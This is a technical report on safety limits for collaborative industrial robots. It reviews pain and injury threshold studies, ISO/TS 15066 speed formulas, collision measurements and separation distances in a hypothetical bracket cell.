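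In a 2024 study, Han and colleagues struck the upper arms and thighs of 37 men with a pendulum of about 13 kilograms. They used a rounded aluminium cylinder and a narrower aluminium wedge.

| Point on the body | Standard's transient limit (N) | Han and colleagues, cylinder (N) | Han and colleagues, wedge (N) | Behrens and colleagues (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper arm (deltoid) | 300 | 272 | 168 | 115 |
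| Thigh | 440 | 311 | 255 | 204 |

Behrens and colleagues strapped the body parts in place, whereas Han's volunteers could recoil, as a worker at a bench usually can. Han's figures are therefore probably the better guide to an ordinary bump, and they still fall below the standard's limits. The freedom to recoil and the shape of the probes may explain much of the difference between the two studies. The difference between the cylinder and wedge results shows that one force limit can't suit every shape. The team also tried to measure pressure, but the blows were too brief for the sensor film to give reliable readings.

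The force needed to cause pain can fall as the contact area grows, whereas under the simple rule of pressure and force it should rise and then level off. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) pressed aluminium squares 7, 14 and 24 millimetres wide against the arms and hands of 11 men. The middle square needed the most force to cause pain at all six points. Just above the elbow, the averages were 20 newtons for the small square, 64 for the middle one and 32 for the large one.

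After the team numbed the skin with an anaesthetic cream, the men tolerated more force from the small and large squares, but there was no clear change with the middle one. Lucas and colleagues suspect a shift from loading the skin to loading deeper tissue, but haven't established the mechanism. The group was small and an operator raised the force by hand, so other teams need to repeat the result. If it holds, a broad, hard surface may start to hurt at a lower force than tests with the usual 14-millimetre plunger suggest.

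### Evidence from injuries

Volunteers can signal when a contact starts to hurt. Ethics committees would not allow tests that continue until a bone breaks, so researchers have used crash-test dummies and animal tissue to study serious injuries.

Haddadin and colleagues at DLR drove robot arms into crash-test dummies and calculated the head injury criterion (HIC), a measure of how violently the head accelerates. The formula is HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × a^2.5, where a is the head's average acceleration between times t₁ and t₂, in multiples of gravity. The analyst chooses the interval that gives the highest result. An average of 50 times gravity for 15 milliseconds gives about 265, while US car tests allow up to 700 over an interval of that length. The team found that at speeds up to about 2 metres per second, even a very heavy robot produces HIC values well below the car industry's thresholds if the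 head is free to move.

That finding is reassuring about severe brain injury but doesn't help much in setting a contact limit. A blow can break a cheekbone or split the skin without producing a high HIC. The criterion is also calculated from the head's acceleration, so it can't measure the risk that a heavy robot will kill someone whose head is pinned against a wall.

Haddadin and colleagues later dropped weights of various shapes onto pig tissue, and medical experts examined the damage. Han and colleagues explain that this work linked injury to the robot's speed, shape and effective mass, which is the mass the arm presents at the point and in the direction of contact. Haddadin's team then used the results to control a robot. Other researchers have used animal tissue to look for the energy per unit of area at which internal bleeding begins. Pig skin resembles human skin mechanically, but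 tests on it can't measure pain, and dead tissue doesn't swell or bruise as living tissue does.

Evidence is still limited on bruises and swelling, which fall between pain and broken bones in severity. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that these blunt injuries begin at about three times the force at which pain begins. In 2022 they knew of only one pilot study that had examined the onset of injury in several people. In 2023 Behrens and others published a statistical model of blunt injuries to the hand and arm. But Lucas and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the relationship between pain and injury was still not fully explained.

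Han's 2022 experiment also provides evidence on bruising, because the operator pressed each point until the man could bear no more. That took 2.4 to 6.1 times the force at which pain began, depending on the point. Few of the men had bruises when the team photographed their skin at least a day later, and a specialist judged that none needed hospital treatment. Many were still tender to pressure at the base of the neck and the breastbone. The paper's text reports no skin reaction of grade 3 or above on the team's scale, but the captions label two of the photographs as grade 3 purpura, a purple discolouration from bleeding under the skin.

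### Pain or injury as the criterion

Critics of the pain criterion argue that it makes robots too slow to be worth using. The permitted speed rises with the permitted force, so tripling the force limit could let an arm move up to three times as fast. Demaitre (2016), in *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research*, reported the view that the mere onset of pain was an unsuitable threshold because it would restrict force and pressure. Behrens and colleagues expect pain limits to make robots slow and want the field to discuss adding the onset of injury to future standards. Han and colleagues (2022) go further and propose the greatest bearable pain as a criterion, which they expect to raise productivity at little extra risk.

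Defenders reply that pain is the only one of these thresholds that researchers can readily measure on large numbers of people. Park and colleagues say the standard uses pain partly for this reason, since accurate data on mild injuries did not exist and collecting them raises ethical problems. They also argue that pain starts before injury, so a limit based on pain leaves a margin for error. The Mainz results and Park's own support this argument. In 4,050 photographs taken after pressing, a dermatologist found mostly dents and redness that faded within hours, and only four scratches.

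The greatest bearable pain is a poor replacement, although the critics are right that a contact can hurt without doing harm. Han's volunteers knew that the operator would stop when they asked, but a trapped worker can't count on the robot to stop. Three-quarters of the volunteers could not bear more than the third-quartile force. Each man was also tested only once, whereas a worker may bump into the same arm many times a year, and the Mainz bruises appeared only after repeated pressing.

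The onset of injury is a more serious candidate for the contact limit, once researchers have measured it on more people and more parts of the body. But the present force limits already allow forces well above the onset of pain on much of the body, which weakens the argument about productivity. Replacing them with the pain limits that Behrens and colleagues propose would cut the permitted force on the breastbone from 140 newtons to 80, and so slow robots down further. It would barely change the limit for the hand, the most likely point of contact in the bracket cell.

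DGUV describes a compromise in which the risk assessment determines whether the limit is based on pain or on the onset of injury. This seems sensible, because everyday contact with the arm should not hurt, while a small bruise may be acceptable if the arm can hit the worker only after a rare fault. But an integrator has to know in advance how often contact will happen, and workers who find a robot harmless may let it touch them more often.

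### People the studies left out

Many of the volunteers were healthy young men. Only men took part in the studies by Park et al., Lucas et al. and Han et al. (2024 and 2026). Too few women applied for Han's 2024 study, and the funder of the 2026 study asked for men only. The Mainz and Fraunhofer studies included women, and both found that women often felt pain at lower forces than men.

The difference between men and women is large at some points on the body. Behrens and colleagues calculated their proposed limits for a workforce that is 70% male. By their model, a blunt object pressing on the breastbone with the proposed 80 newtons would hurt about 61% of men and 93% of women. At the standard's current limit of 140 newtons, it would hurt about 91% of men and 99% of women. An integrator whose workforce is mostly female could use the same model to calculate a lower limit.

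The evidence on age is mixed. In Park's study, men under 30 had lower thresholds than older men, by up to a third at some points. But Lucas and colleagues cite several studies in which older people were more sensitive. Cámara, Gharbo and Egloff (2020), in *Age and Gender as Factors of Pressure Sensitivity of Pain-Free Persons*, note that earlier studies point to greater sensitivity in women and the elderly, but that estimates of the difference vary widely. The oldest volunteers in the Mainz and Fraunhofer studies were of working age, and none of these studies tested children.

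Researchers also screened out many people who work in factories. Han and colleagues excluded people with diabetes or high blood pressure, and Lucas and colleagues excluded those with blood-clotting disorders, who may bruise more easily. The Mainz team believes that very anxious people stayed away because the announcement mentioned pain, and argues that this matters little because people who choose to work with robots are probably less fearful. That may be true of workers who volunteer for a new robot cell, but many have no say in whether their employer installs one.

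The Mainz team also left out the eyes, the larynx and the female breast, and skipped the feet because factory workers wear safety shoes. The Fraunhofer doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there might affect nearby nerves and make a volunteer lose consciousness. Behrens and colleagues estimated the muscle's limits by multiplying the temple's limits by 1.2. They also warn that sensitivity varies over short distances, so a limit measured at one point may not hold for the whole region.

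These gaps matter most outside factories. ISO's standard doesn't apply there, but a designer of a hospital or household robot may still use the table because there are few alternatives. A patient taking blood thinners could bruise at a force that left Han's volunteers unmarked, and a child's face may be level with a robot arm that would touch an adult's hip. At home, a robot's wheel may also roll over a bare foot.

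## Turning the contact limit into a speed and measuring the result

A programmer can set the speed of the arm in the bracket cell but not the force of an accidental collision. The integrator therefore has to calculate a speed at which a collision should stay within the contact limit, and then stage collisions to check. ISO/TS 15066 provides a formula for the speed that takes only a few minutes to use, but real robots often hit much harder or softer than it predicts.

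### From force to speed

The formula treats a collision as two masses, the robot's arm and the body part it hits, with a spring between them. The spring represents the body's soft tissue, which pushes back harder the further the arm presses in.

Some of the arm's energy goes into pushing the body part along instead of compressing the tissue. Engineers allow for this with the reduced mass μ, which they calculate from the robot's effective mass mᵣ and the mass of the body part mₕ:

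1/μ = 1/mᵣ + 1/mₕ

If the arm and the body part approach each other at speed v, the energy that compresses the tissue is ½μv². A spring of stiffness k stores an energy of F²/2k when it pushes back with force F. Setting the two equal, ½μv² = F²/2k, and solving for v gives

v = F / √(μk)

Substituting the force limit for F gives the highest permitted speed. The specification uses M/2 + mₗ for the robot's effective mass, where M is the mass of all the moving parts and mₗ is the payload, including the gripper.

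Suppose the arm in the bracket cell is a UR10e, a mid-sized arm from Universal Robots. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, put its effective mass at 10.87 kilograms. The specification gives a hand a mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, or 75,000 newtons per metre. If the hand can recoil, 1/μ is 1/10.87 + 1/0.6, so the reduced mass μ is 0.569 kilograms. The square root of 0.569 × 75,000 is about 206.5, and dividing the transient limit of 280 newtons by that gives a speed limit of 1.36 metres per second.

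| Contact | Force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Mass of body part (kg) | Reduced mass (kg) | Permitted speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to recoil | 280 | 75 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 1.36 |
| Chest, free to recoil | 280 | 25 | 40 | 8.55 | 0.61 |
| Hand, clamped, transient limit | 280 | 75 | Infinite | 10.87 | 0.31 |
| Hand, clamped, quasi-static limit | 140 | 75 | Infinite | 10.87 | 0.16 |

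The chest has softer tissue than the hand but has a lower speed limit, because it is too heavy to move out of the way. A free hand is so light that the robot's mass hardly affects the speed limit. Even an infinitely heavy robot could move at 1.32 metres per second without exceeding the hand's contact limit.

A hand trapped against the bench can't move away. The specification has no formula for this case, so engineers usually adapt the one above by treating the hand's mass as infinite. The reduced mass then equals the robot's effective mass, and the permitted speed falls to less than a quarter of the speed for a free hand. The payload also matters more, since two kilograms of gripper and bracket would lower the clamped speed from 0.31 to 0.28 metres per second but the free-hand speed by only about 0.01.

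Using the free-hand speed where a hand can be trapped would be a serious mistake. At 1.36 metres per second the arm carries about 10 joules, but the force on a trapped hand reaches 280 newtons once its tissue has absorbed about half a joule. By the same formula, the force on the trapped hand would be more than 1,200 newtons.

The formula covers force only. For a small contact area, F has to be the lower force that the pressure limit allows.

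### Why half the arm's mass can mislead

A real arm's effective mass depends on where and in which direction someone pushes it, but the M/2 rule gives the same value in every posture. For example, a uniform 12-kilogram bar that pivots at one end has an effective mass of only 4 kilograms when someone pushes the free end sideways, because most of the bar moves more slowly than that end. For a sideways push at the midpoint, the effective mass is 16 kilograms. A push along the bar towards the pivot doesn't move it at all, so the effective mass in that direction is infinite. The M/2 rule gives 6 kilograms in all three cases.

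A robot arm is a chain of such bars. Its effective mass m in a direction u is given by

1/m = uᵀ J(q) A(q)⁻¹ J(q)ᵀ u

where q is the set of joint angles. The inertia matrix A describes how strongly the arm resists acceleration at its joints, and the Jacobian J converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. Both change whenever the arm moves.

A part of a robot with high effective mass can still hit gently if it moves slowly. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *A Virtual Pressure and Force Sensor for Safety Evaluation*, simulated a UR5, a smaller arm from Universal Robots, as its tip moved along a straight line. Partway along, the effective mass at one point on the third link rose sharply, but the predicted force stayed low because that point moved slowly. A point on the fifth link moved much faster, and a collision there would have hit a forehead with 3.38 times the quasi-static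 limit. The team used that limit because foreheads have no transient limit.

Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, argue that the M/2 rule usually overstates the mass and so slows robots unnecessarily. Kirschner and colleagues' figures for a Franka Emika arm fit this view. The M/2 rule gives 5.54 kilograms, but the posture-dependent formula gives 2.9, which would raise the permitted speed against a clamped hand from 0.43 to 0.60 metres per second. Benzi and colleagues also object that the specification assumes no rebound, whereas real collisions are partly elastic. This objection is weaker, because in the two-mass model the force peaks before any rebound.

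Even the M/2 rule can give different effective masses for the same robot. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022) also studied a UR10e in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, but they estimated its effective mass at 15 kilograms instead of 10.87, apparently because they counted more of the arm as moving. This higher estimate lowers the permitted speed against a clamped hand from 0.31 to 0.26 metres per second.

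Svarny and colleagues also calculated an effective mass from measured collisions. They added up the force over time until it peaked, then divided the total by the arm's speed before impact. In some slow collisions, the result was about 60 kilograms, nearly five times the 12.5 kilograms that the posture-dependent formula gave. The whole robot weighs only 33.5 kilograms, so inertia alone can't explain the difference. The motors were probably still pushing when the arm hit the device, which a more accurate mass would not correct for.

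### Control methods for raising the permitted speed

One way researchers have tried to raise the permitted speed is to change the controller so that the arm behaves as if it were lighter. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi did this with a variable form of impedance control, which multiplies the arm's effective mass by a factor λ between 0 and 1. In the ISO formula, halving the mass of the UR10e raises the permitted speed against a clamped hand by 41%, from 0.31 to 0.44 metres per second. Against a free hand, the gain is only about 3%.

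A simulated arm with three joints moved in a plane towards a person. A conventional controller that kept to the ISO speed limit took 3.86 seconds to finish. With λ at 0.75 the arm took 3.39 seconds, and with λ at 0.5 it took 2.84 seconds, with about 2% more motor effort.

The method assumes error-free force readings, which no real sensor provides. Software can make an arm feel lighter only after a sensor has registered the contact and the motors have responded. By then the force may already have peaked, since Shin and colleagues report that an impact lasts 10 to 20 milliseconds. This simulation did not test whether a collision would be gentler, because the arm's target was more than 2 metres from the person.

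Benzi and colleagues limited the arm's energy directly, without converting the limit into a speed. Their controller tracks the energy the arm may still use as the level of a virtual "energy tank". Every millisecond it calculates how much energy the next command would take from the tank. If the level would drop below a set minimum, the controller weakens the command without changing its direction. Braking puts energy back. If the tank starts with 5.0 joules and has a minimum of 3.4, an arm starting from rest can never have more than 1.6 joules of kinetic energy. The controller doesn't need an accurate model of the arm's masses.

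In a simulation, a seven-jointed KUKA arm moved near a person's chest and then near the shoulders. As the nearest body part changed, the controller raised the energy limit from 1.6 to 2.5 joules. In both parts of the motion, the arm went faster than the ISO formula allowed, but near the end it had to slow to below the ISO speed to stay within the energy limit. Tip speed is therefore an imperfect guide to the arm's total energy, since other parts of the arm may be moving too.

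The gain in speed is smaller than it looks. The 1.6-joule limit corresponds to the transient limit of 280 newtons on the chest, but the ISO speed used for comparison, 0.29 metres per second, corresponds to the quasi-static limit of 140 newtons. With 280 newtons in both calculations, the ISO speed would have been about 0.58 metres per second. A limit on kinetic energy also doesn't prevent a steady squeeze, because an arm that presses without moving has no kinetic energy. So far the method has worked only in simulation.

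### Staging a collision

The integrator still has to measure the contact forces and pressures in the finished cell. ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) describes test methods for this in factories and professional service settings, and the characteristics the measuring device needs. It does not cover friction or shearing. It also gives no method for finding the contact hazards, so the integrator has to identify those through the risk assessment.

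The measuring device is a plate on a spring with a force sensor. The spring matches the stiffness of the body part, and a rubbery pad on top imitates soft tissue. An integrator can add a pressure-sensitive film to measure how the force spreads over the surface. The device that Svarny and colleagues used for the hand has a spring stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and measures up to 500 newtons, with an error of at most 3 newtons. It takes 1,000 readings per second for five seconds, starting when the force reaches 20 newtons.

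In the bracket cell, one test point would be where the gripper comes down on the bench and could trap the worker's hand. The integrator fixes the device to the bench there and runs the arm's normal program with the real gripper and a bracket in place. Another test point would be where the robot's forearm could bump her upper arm, and there the device has to be able to recoil. Svarny and colleagues put theirs on a carriage on drawer slides. The carriage and device together weighed 5.3 kilograms, almost nine times the standard mass of a hand, so the measured forces were probably higher than a free hand would feel.

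The integrator repeats each collision, typically three times, and checks the force curve. On the back of the hand, the force must stay within 280 newtons for the first half second and within 140 after that. If the force exceeds either limit, the integrator slows the arm, adds padding or changes the path, and then tests again.

### A trapped hand that the robot releases

This half-second rule obscures a disagreement about what "transient" means. Early in ISO/TS 15066, transient contact differs from quasi-static contact only in whether the body part can recoil. Later definitions also mention how long the contact lasts. But many robots back away after detecting a collision. If the gripper presses a worker's hand against the bench for a tenth of a second and then lifts, the contact fits neither of the later definitions, because it is brief but the hand could not recoil. In a white paper, the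 testing company TÜV Austria classifies such a contact as transient if the person can pull away within half a second.

Kirschner and colleagues identified five ways in which an assessor could handle this case.

| Treatment of the hand | Source of the speed | Force limit (N) |
|---|---|---|
| As if free to recoil | ISO formula with a 0.6 kg hand | 280 |
| Unable to recoil | ISO formula with an infinitely heavy hand and M/2 for the robot | 280 |
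| Unable to recoil | ISO formula with an infinitely heavy hand and the posture-dependent robot mass | 280 |
| Clamped, with no allowance for the short duration | Measurement | 140 |
| Clamped, but only briefly | Measurement | 280 |

They then tested the three treatments that use the formula on four commercial robots. For the UR10e, treating the hand as free gave a speed of 1.25 metres per second, and treating it as unable to recoil gave 0.28. All the paper's speeds for the hand are 7 to 10% lower than the formula gives. The team did not test the speeds for a free hand on a clamped one because they expected forces above 500 newtons, the most their device could take. The formula for a clamped hand predicts about 1,130 newtons for the UR10e at 1.25 metres per second.

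For the case in which the hand is treated as infinitely heavy and the M/2 rule is used, the team measured the force near the centre of each robot's working area and at a point 10 to 20 centimetres further out.

| Robot | Effective mass (kg) | Speed (m/s) | Force at centre (N) | Force further out (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR10e | 10.87 | 0.28 | 316 | 230 |
| Franka Emika | 5.54 | 0.40 | 289 | 228 |
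| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 6.75 | 0.36 | 368 | 279 |
| Techman TM5-700 | 11.35 | 0.28 | 427 | 292 |

At these speeds the formula predicts forces of about 255 newtons. Five of the eight results were above the 280-newton limit, including all four at the centre. The Techman arm exceeded the limit by 147 newtons, even though the team had calculated its effective mass from the weight of the whole robot, which should have made the speed lower than necessary. According to the paper's text, the UR10e also exceeded the limit by more than 100 newtons, but the results table shows an excess of 36.

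Using the posture-dependent mass made the results worse. The team could try this only on the Franka arm because they had no full dynamic model for the others. The lower mass allowed a speed of 0.55 metres per second, and the force rose to 413 newtons at the centre and 347 further out. By the formula, the force at the centre corresponds to a mass of about 7.5 kilograms, but the dynamic model gave 2.9. Kirschner and colleagues note that the force also depends on how sensitively the robot detects contact and how far it travels while braking, neither of which is in the formula.

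The formula seems to underestimate forces on the back as well, although the team concluded the opposite. The transient limit for the back is 420 newtons, and with the back clamped they measured only 147 to 311 newtons. They reasoned that the formula overestimates the force by more than 100 newtons and slows robots unnecessarily. But the forces were low because the team had reused the speeds for the hand. For a clamped back at those speeds, the formula predicts only about 175 newtons, and seven of the eight forces were higher. At the faster speeds the team had calculated for a back that could recoil, the KUKA and Techman arms exceeded the limit by just over 20 newtons.

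The remaining options rely on measurement, which takes time. Kirschner and colleagues needed about half an hour to set up each test and then about six rounds of three collisions to find the fastest acceptable speed. The whole process took 52 minutes for one contact point and one body part. Three contact points and two body parts would take about 5.2 hours, not counting any time spent measuring pressure or changing the path. A factory that rearranges its cells every week could lose most of a working day each week to testing.

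There is a reasonable case for applying the higher limit when the robot reliably retracts. Behrens and colleagues strapped volunteers in place and found that they still tolerated more force from a blow than from steady pressure, so a short duration seems to help even when the body part can't recoil. But if the robot fails to retract, the hand stays trapped. An assessor should therefore use the 280-newton limit only if the retraction is as reliable as any other safety function, and otherwise use the 140-newton limit.

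### Collision detection and soft covers

Robots react differently to collisions. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2020), a UR10e and a smaller KUKA iiwa came down on a measuring device fixed to a table. The UR10e bounced back every time and never clamped the device, while the KUKA stayed in place and oscillated against it. An assessor might therefore accept the 280-newton limit for the UR10e but insist on 140 newtons for the KUKA, although both arms made the same movement.

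Retraction can end the squeeze but may come too late to reduce the first peak. Shin and colleagues argue that a protective stop does little to reduce the force of a 10-to-20-millisecond impact, because the robot takes too long to detect the contact and respond. The 2022 study by Svarny and colleagues suggests this holds for free contacts but not clamped ones.

That study recorded 2,250 collisions with and without AIRSKIN, a soft cover made of air-filled pads. When something presses on a pad, the air pressure inside rises and the pad signals the robot to stop. The cover costs 9,000 to 16,000 euros, depending on the robot. Two authors work for Blue Danube Robotics, which makes AIRSKIN, but the team published all the data.

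In free contacts, the padding lowered the peak force by about 40% on the UR10e and 45% on the KUKA iiwa, whether or not the pads also signalled a stop. In clamped contacts, the reduction depended heavily on the type of stop. On the UR10e, at its least restrictive safety setting, padding alone lowered the peak by an average of 6%. Pads that triggered the robot's ordinary safeguard stop lowered it by 10%, while pads that triggered its emergency stop lowered it by 56%. The UR10e reacted about equally fast with either stop, so the difference came from how it stopped.

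With the emergency stop, the UR10e no longer bounced back, so it kept the device clamped, though with less than 140 newtons. That force is within the limits, but a worker whose hand was clamped this way might need help to free it.

Svarny and colleagues also added the padding to the ISO formula. A pad with stiffness kₛ that can compress by a distance dₛ absorbs an energy of ½kₛdₛ² before it is flat, so the energy balance becomes

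½μv² = F²/2k + ½kₛdₛ²

The pad has a stiffness of 3,000 newtons per metre and absorbs 0.38 joules when compressed by 16 millimetres. A clamped hand can absorb 0.52 joules before the force reaches 280 newtons. Padding therefore raises the permitted speed from 0.26 to 0.35 metres per second, based on the team's estimate of the UR10e's mass. The new formula predicted the forces from padded robots better than the original did. It can't predict the force of very slow collisions, because it assumes that the pad is completely flattened.

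Measured permissible speeds varied widely around these predictions. At one test position, the bare UR10e exceeded 280 newtons even at 0.2 metres per second, the slowest speed tested, although the formula permits 0.26. With the pads connected to the emergency stop, the robot stayed within both limits at speeds up to at least 0.45 metres per second in all three clamped positions. If the assessor applies the 140-newton limit throughout, the original formula permits only 0.13 metres per second.

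The team also tested a KUKA Cybertech, an ordinary industrial robot weighing about 255 kilograms. In free contacts, it stayed below 280 newtons at up to 0.6 metres per second, even without padding. In clamped contacts at one position, it exceeded 500 newtons at speeds above 0.3 metres per second, although the pads signalled it to stop. For a robot this heavy, keeping hands out of places where it could trap them is much more effective than slowing it slightly.

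### Maps of collision force

An integrator can save time by measuring a few points and estimating the rest. In a 2020 study, Svarny and colleagues made 934 measurements at speeds of 0.2 to 0.4 metres per second and at various heights and distances from the robot's base. They fitted an equation that predicts the force from the speed, height and distance, and they call the result a collision force map. Fitting the equation took measurements at only nine positions and three speeds per robot.

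For the UR10e at 0.3 metres per second, the fitted equation gives about 450 newtons at a point 0.61 metres out from the base and 0.14 metres above it. At 0.89 metres out and 0.46 metres up, it gives about 210 newtons. The ISO formula, with the team's figure for the mass, gives 318 newtons at both points. A speed limit based on that formula would make the robot needlessly slow at the far point and dangerous at the near one. Kirschner and colleagues also found that forces on the hand were lower further from the base for all four robots.

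Moving the bench can therefore reduce contact force as much as slowing the arm. At 0.8 metres out and 0.4 metres up, the UR10e could move at 0.16 metres per second under the 140-newton limit and 0.36 metres per second under the 280-newton limit, so applying the higher limit more than doubles the allowed speed.

The maps underestimated the measured force by at most 4% for the UR10e and 9% for the KUKA, so Svarny and colleagues suggest adding 10% to every prediction. Repeated collisions of the UR10e at the same point varied by only a few newtons. But each map applies to one robot with particular safety settings, and these maps cover only downward collisions with the last joint. The device was fixed to the table, so the tests didn't include a hand moving up towards the gripper.

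Kirschner and colleagues also recommend maps, but for choosing the first test speed. An integrator could look up a speed that should give about 280 newtons and then need only a few trials instead of six rounds. This use is sensible because measurement would expose a mistake in the map. Shin and colleagues propose a computer model that predicts both force and pressure along the robot's path. The model took 0.59 seconds to calculate a collision, which is fast enough for planning but slow for a controller that has to react to a moving person.

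### What the 2025 edition changed

In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 with the earlier documents and found that it keeps the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066. A new clause requires integrators to measure forces and pressures in contact events, and an informative annex describes how, covering the springs, damping materials and choice of worst cases. The instruction handbook for a PFL application must also state the effective masses, contact areas and biomechanical limits, so that a later assessor can check the integrator's assumptions.

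The new edition probably hasn't settled how to treat a hand that the robot traps and quickly releases. Kirschner and colleagues looked at a 2020 draft, which moved the original definitions into footnotes and added advice on measurement. They concluded that the draft still didn't separate whether the body part can recoil from how long the force lasts. Hartmann and colleagues and IBF Solutions both describe the published edition as separating the two types of contact by whether the body part can recoil, and neither mentions a category for brief clamping.

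Kirschner and colleagues propose calling a contact "constrained" or "unconstrained" depending on whether the body part can recoil, and separately calling its force "dynamic" or "quasi-static" depending on how long it lasts. A brief trap would then be a constrained contact with a dynamic force, and the standard could give it its own limit. Until the standard does so, two assessors could measure the same 200-newton peak on a trapped hand and disagree about whether the cell passes. The integrator should agree on the limit with the customer before testing and record the reasons for it.

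Because measurement is mandatory, an integrator cannot rely on a calculated speed alone. But Hartmann and colleagues expect the requirement to raise costs even for simple cells and perhaps to discourage some firms from using collaborative robots. They hope that simulation will reduce the number of tests by showing where the worst contacts are likely, and that it may eventually replace much of the physical testing. The results from Kirschner and from Svarny suggest that such a simulation would have to include the robot's collision response, which manufacturers usually keep secret. For work that needs higher speeds, Hartmann and colleagues think that SSM or a fence will often remain the better choice.

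## Setting the distance between person and robot

To use speed and separation monitoring (SSM) in the bracket cell, the integrator first calculates a protective distance, which is the smallest gap between the worker and the moving arm that still leaves the arm time to stop. A safety function has to stop the arm whenever the worker is closer than this distance.

### The distance formula

ISO/TS 15066 adds up six lengths:

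S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Zₕ + Zᵣ

| Term | Meaning | How the integrator obtains it |
|---|---|---|
| Sₕ = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) | Distance the person covers until the arm is at rest | A standard speed for people, or a measured one |
| Sᵣ = vᵣTᵣ | Distance the arm covers before it starts to brake | The arm's speed towards the person and the delays in the sensor, safety controller and arm |
| Sₛ | Distance the arm covers while braking | The manufacturer's stopping data, or a measurement; ½vᵣTₛ if the arm slows evenly |
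| C | How far a hand can get into the sensing field before the sensor detects it | The sensor's resolution and position |
| Zₕ and Zᵣ | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the arm | Data sheets or calibration |

Here vₕ and vᵣ are the speeds of the person and the arm towards each other, Tᵣ is the reaction time and Tₛ the braking time.

Most cells don't measure the person's speed, so integrators use the walking speed of 1.6 metres per second from ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), covers people aged 14 and over and excludes running, jumping and falling. A worker who lunges for a falling bracket may therefore reach the arm sooner than calculated.

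*Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives a speed of 2.0 metres per second for the arms and hands. If the distance calculated at that speed is more than 500 millimetres, the integrator may recalculate it at the lower speed of 1.6 metres per second, but the distance must still be at least 500 millimetres. An integrator who measures the total stopping time must use the highest of ten measurements.

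The 2024 edition also adds the distance that a moving hazard travels towards the person after detection. For an arm that moves at constant speed and then brakes evenly, this distance equals Sᵣ + Sₛ, so the two standards give the same result. If the arm could still be speeding up when the sensor detects the person, the 2024 formula adds more than Sᵣ + Sₛ.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on applying the formula. In *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, Marvel and Norcross (2016) describe SSM as a function that external observer systems add to the cell. The reaction time must therefore include the delays of every device between the scanner and the brakes, and these devices may come from several manufacturers.

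### From a small bench to a fast arm

In *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to a UR5 arm sharing a small table with a person. They assumed the person's hand moved at up to 0.8 metres per second and the arm at 0.3, with a reaction time of 0.08 seconds and a braking time of 0.15. They allowed 0.08 metres for intrusion and 0.02 for each of the two position errors.

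The hand covers 0.8 × 0.23 = 0.184 metres before the arm stops. The arm travels 0.024 metres before braking and 0.023 metres while braking, and the allowances add 0.12 metres. The total is about 0.35 metres, and the person's movement accounts for over half of it.

Zhang and colleagues assumed a human speed of 0.8 metres per second because the workspace was small, but a person can reach quickly across a small table. At the standard speed of 1.6 metres per second, the separation distance is about 0.53 metres.

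The protective distance grows quickly as the arm gets faster. The table compares the arm at the shared table with a hypothetical industrial arm that has the same 0.12 metres of allowances. The floor area is calculated on the assumption that each arm can reach 0.8 metres in every direction and must stop whenever someone comes within the protective distance of the area it can reach.

| Arm | Person's speed (m/s) | Arm's speed (m/s) | Reaction time (s) | Braking time (s) | Distance (m) | Floor area (m²) |
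|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared table, as in the study | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 4.2 |
| Shared table, standard walking speed | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 5.6 |
| Industrial arm | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.01 | 10.3 |
| Industrial arm | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 2.04 | 25.3 |
| Industrial arm, heavy payload | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 3.08 | 47.3 |

Doubling the industrial arm's speed doubles the distance and multiplies the floor area by about two and a half. A heavy payload that lengthens the braking time from 0.6 to 1 second adds another metre. An integrator who measures the braking time with an empty gripper may therefore set a distance that is too short for the loaded arm.

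*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensors that detect nearby objects, gives a much smaller distance of 0.236 metres for a UR10e moving at 5 metres per second. This excludes the intrusion allowance and the error in the person's position. It also assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and travels only 50 millimetres while stopping. An arm that slowed evenly from 5 metres per second in that time would travel 250 millimetres, which raises the total to 0.44 metres, and would have to brake at about five times the acceleration of gravity. The reaction time of 4 milliseconds covers only two cycles of the arm's control loop and leaves no time for the sensor to respond.

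### Time spent inside the limit

When a hand came too close to the arm in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the controller simulated springs that pushed the arm away from the hand, so it backed off and then returned instead of stopping. The arm was programmed to hold its place at the centre of the table while a participant put 16 blocks around it. The team did five runs at each of five settings, and every run lasted more than a minute.

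With the weakest springs, the arm and the hand were closer than the 35-centimetre limit for an average of 4.6 seconds per run. Stronger springs with a longer range cut this to 0.5 seconds and raised the average closest approach from 22 to 30 centimetres. Adding a simulated damper to the weakest springs to resist fast approaches helped little. The arm and the hand still spent 4.1 seconds inside the limit, and their closest approach was 20 centimetres.

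Even the best setting did not meet the SSM requirement, because the arm could still be moving inside the protective distance. With the limit at 0.53 metres, the arm would probably have spent much longer inside. The team also measured only the distance from the tip of the arm to the nearest tracked point on the hand, so the robot's elbow could have come closer to the participant's head without appearing in the results.

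The participants were not necessarily in danger for those 4.6 seconds, because the formula assumes that the person and the arm are moving towards each other at top speed. An arm backing away from a slow hand needs less room. The springs could be a first layer that makes protective stops rarer, but the cell would still need the stop function.

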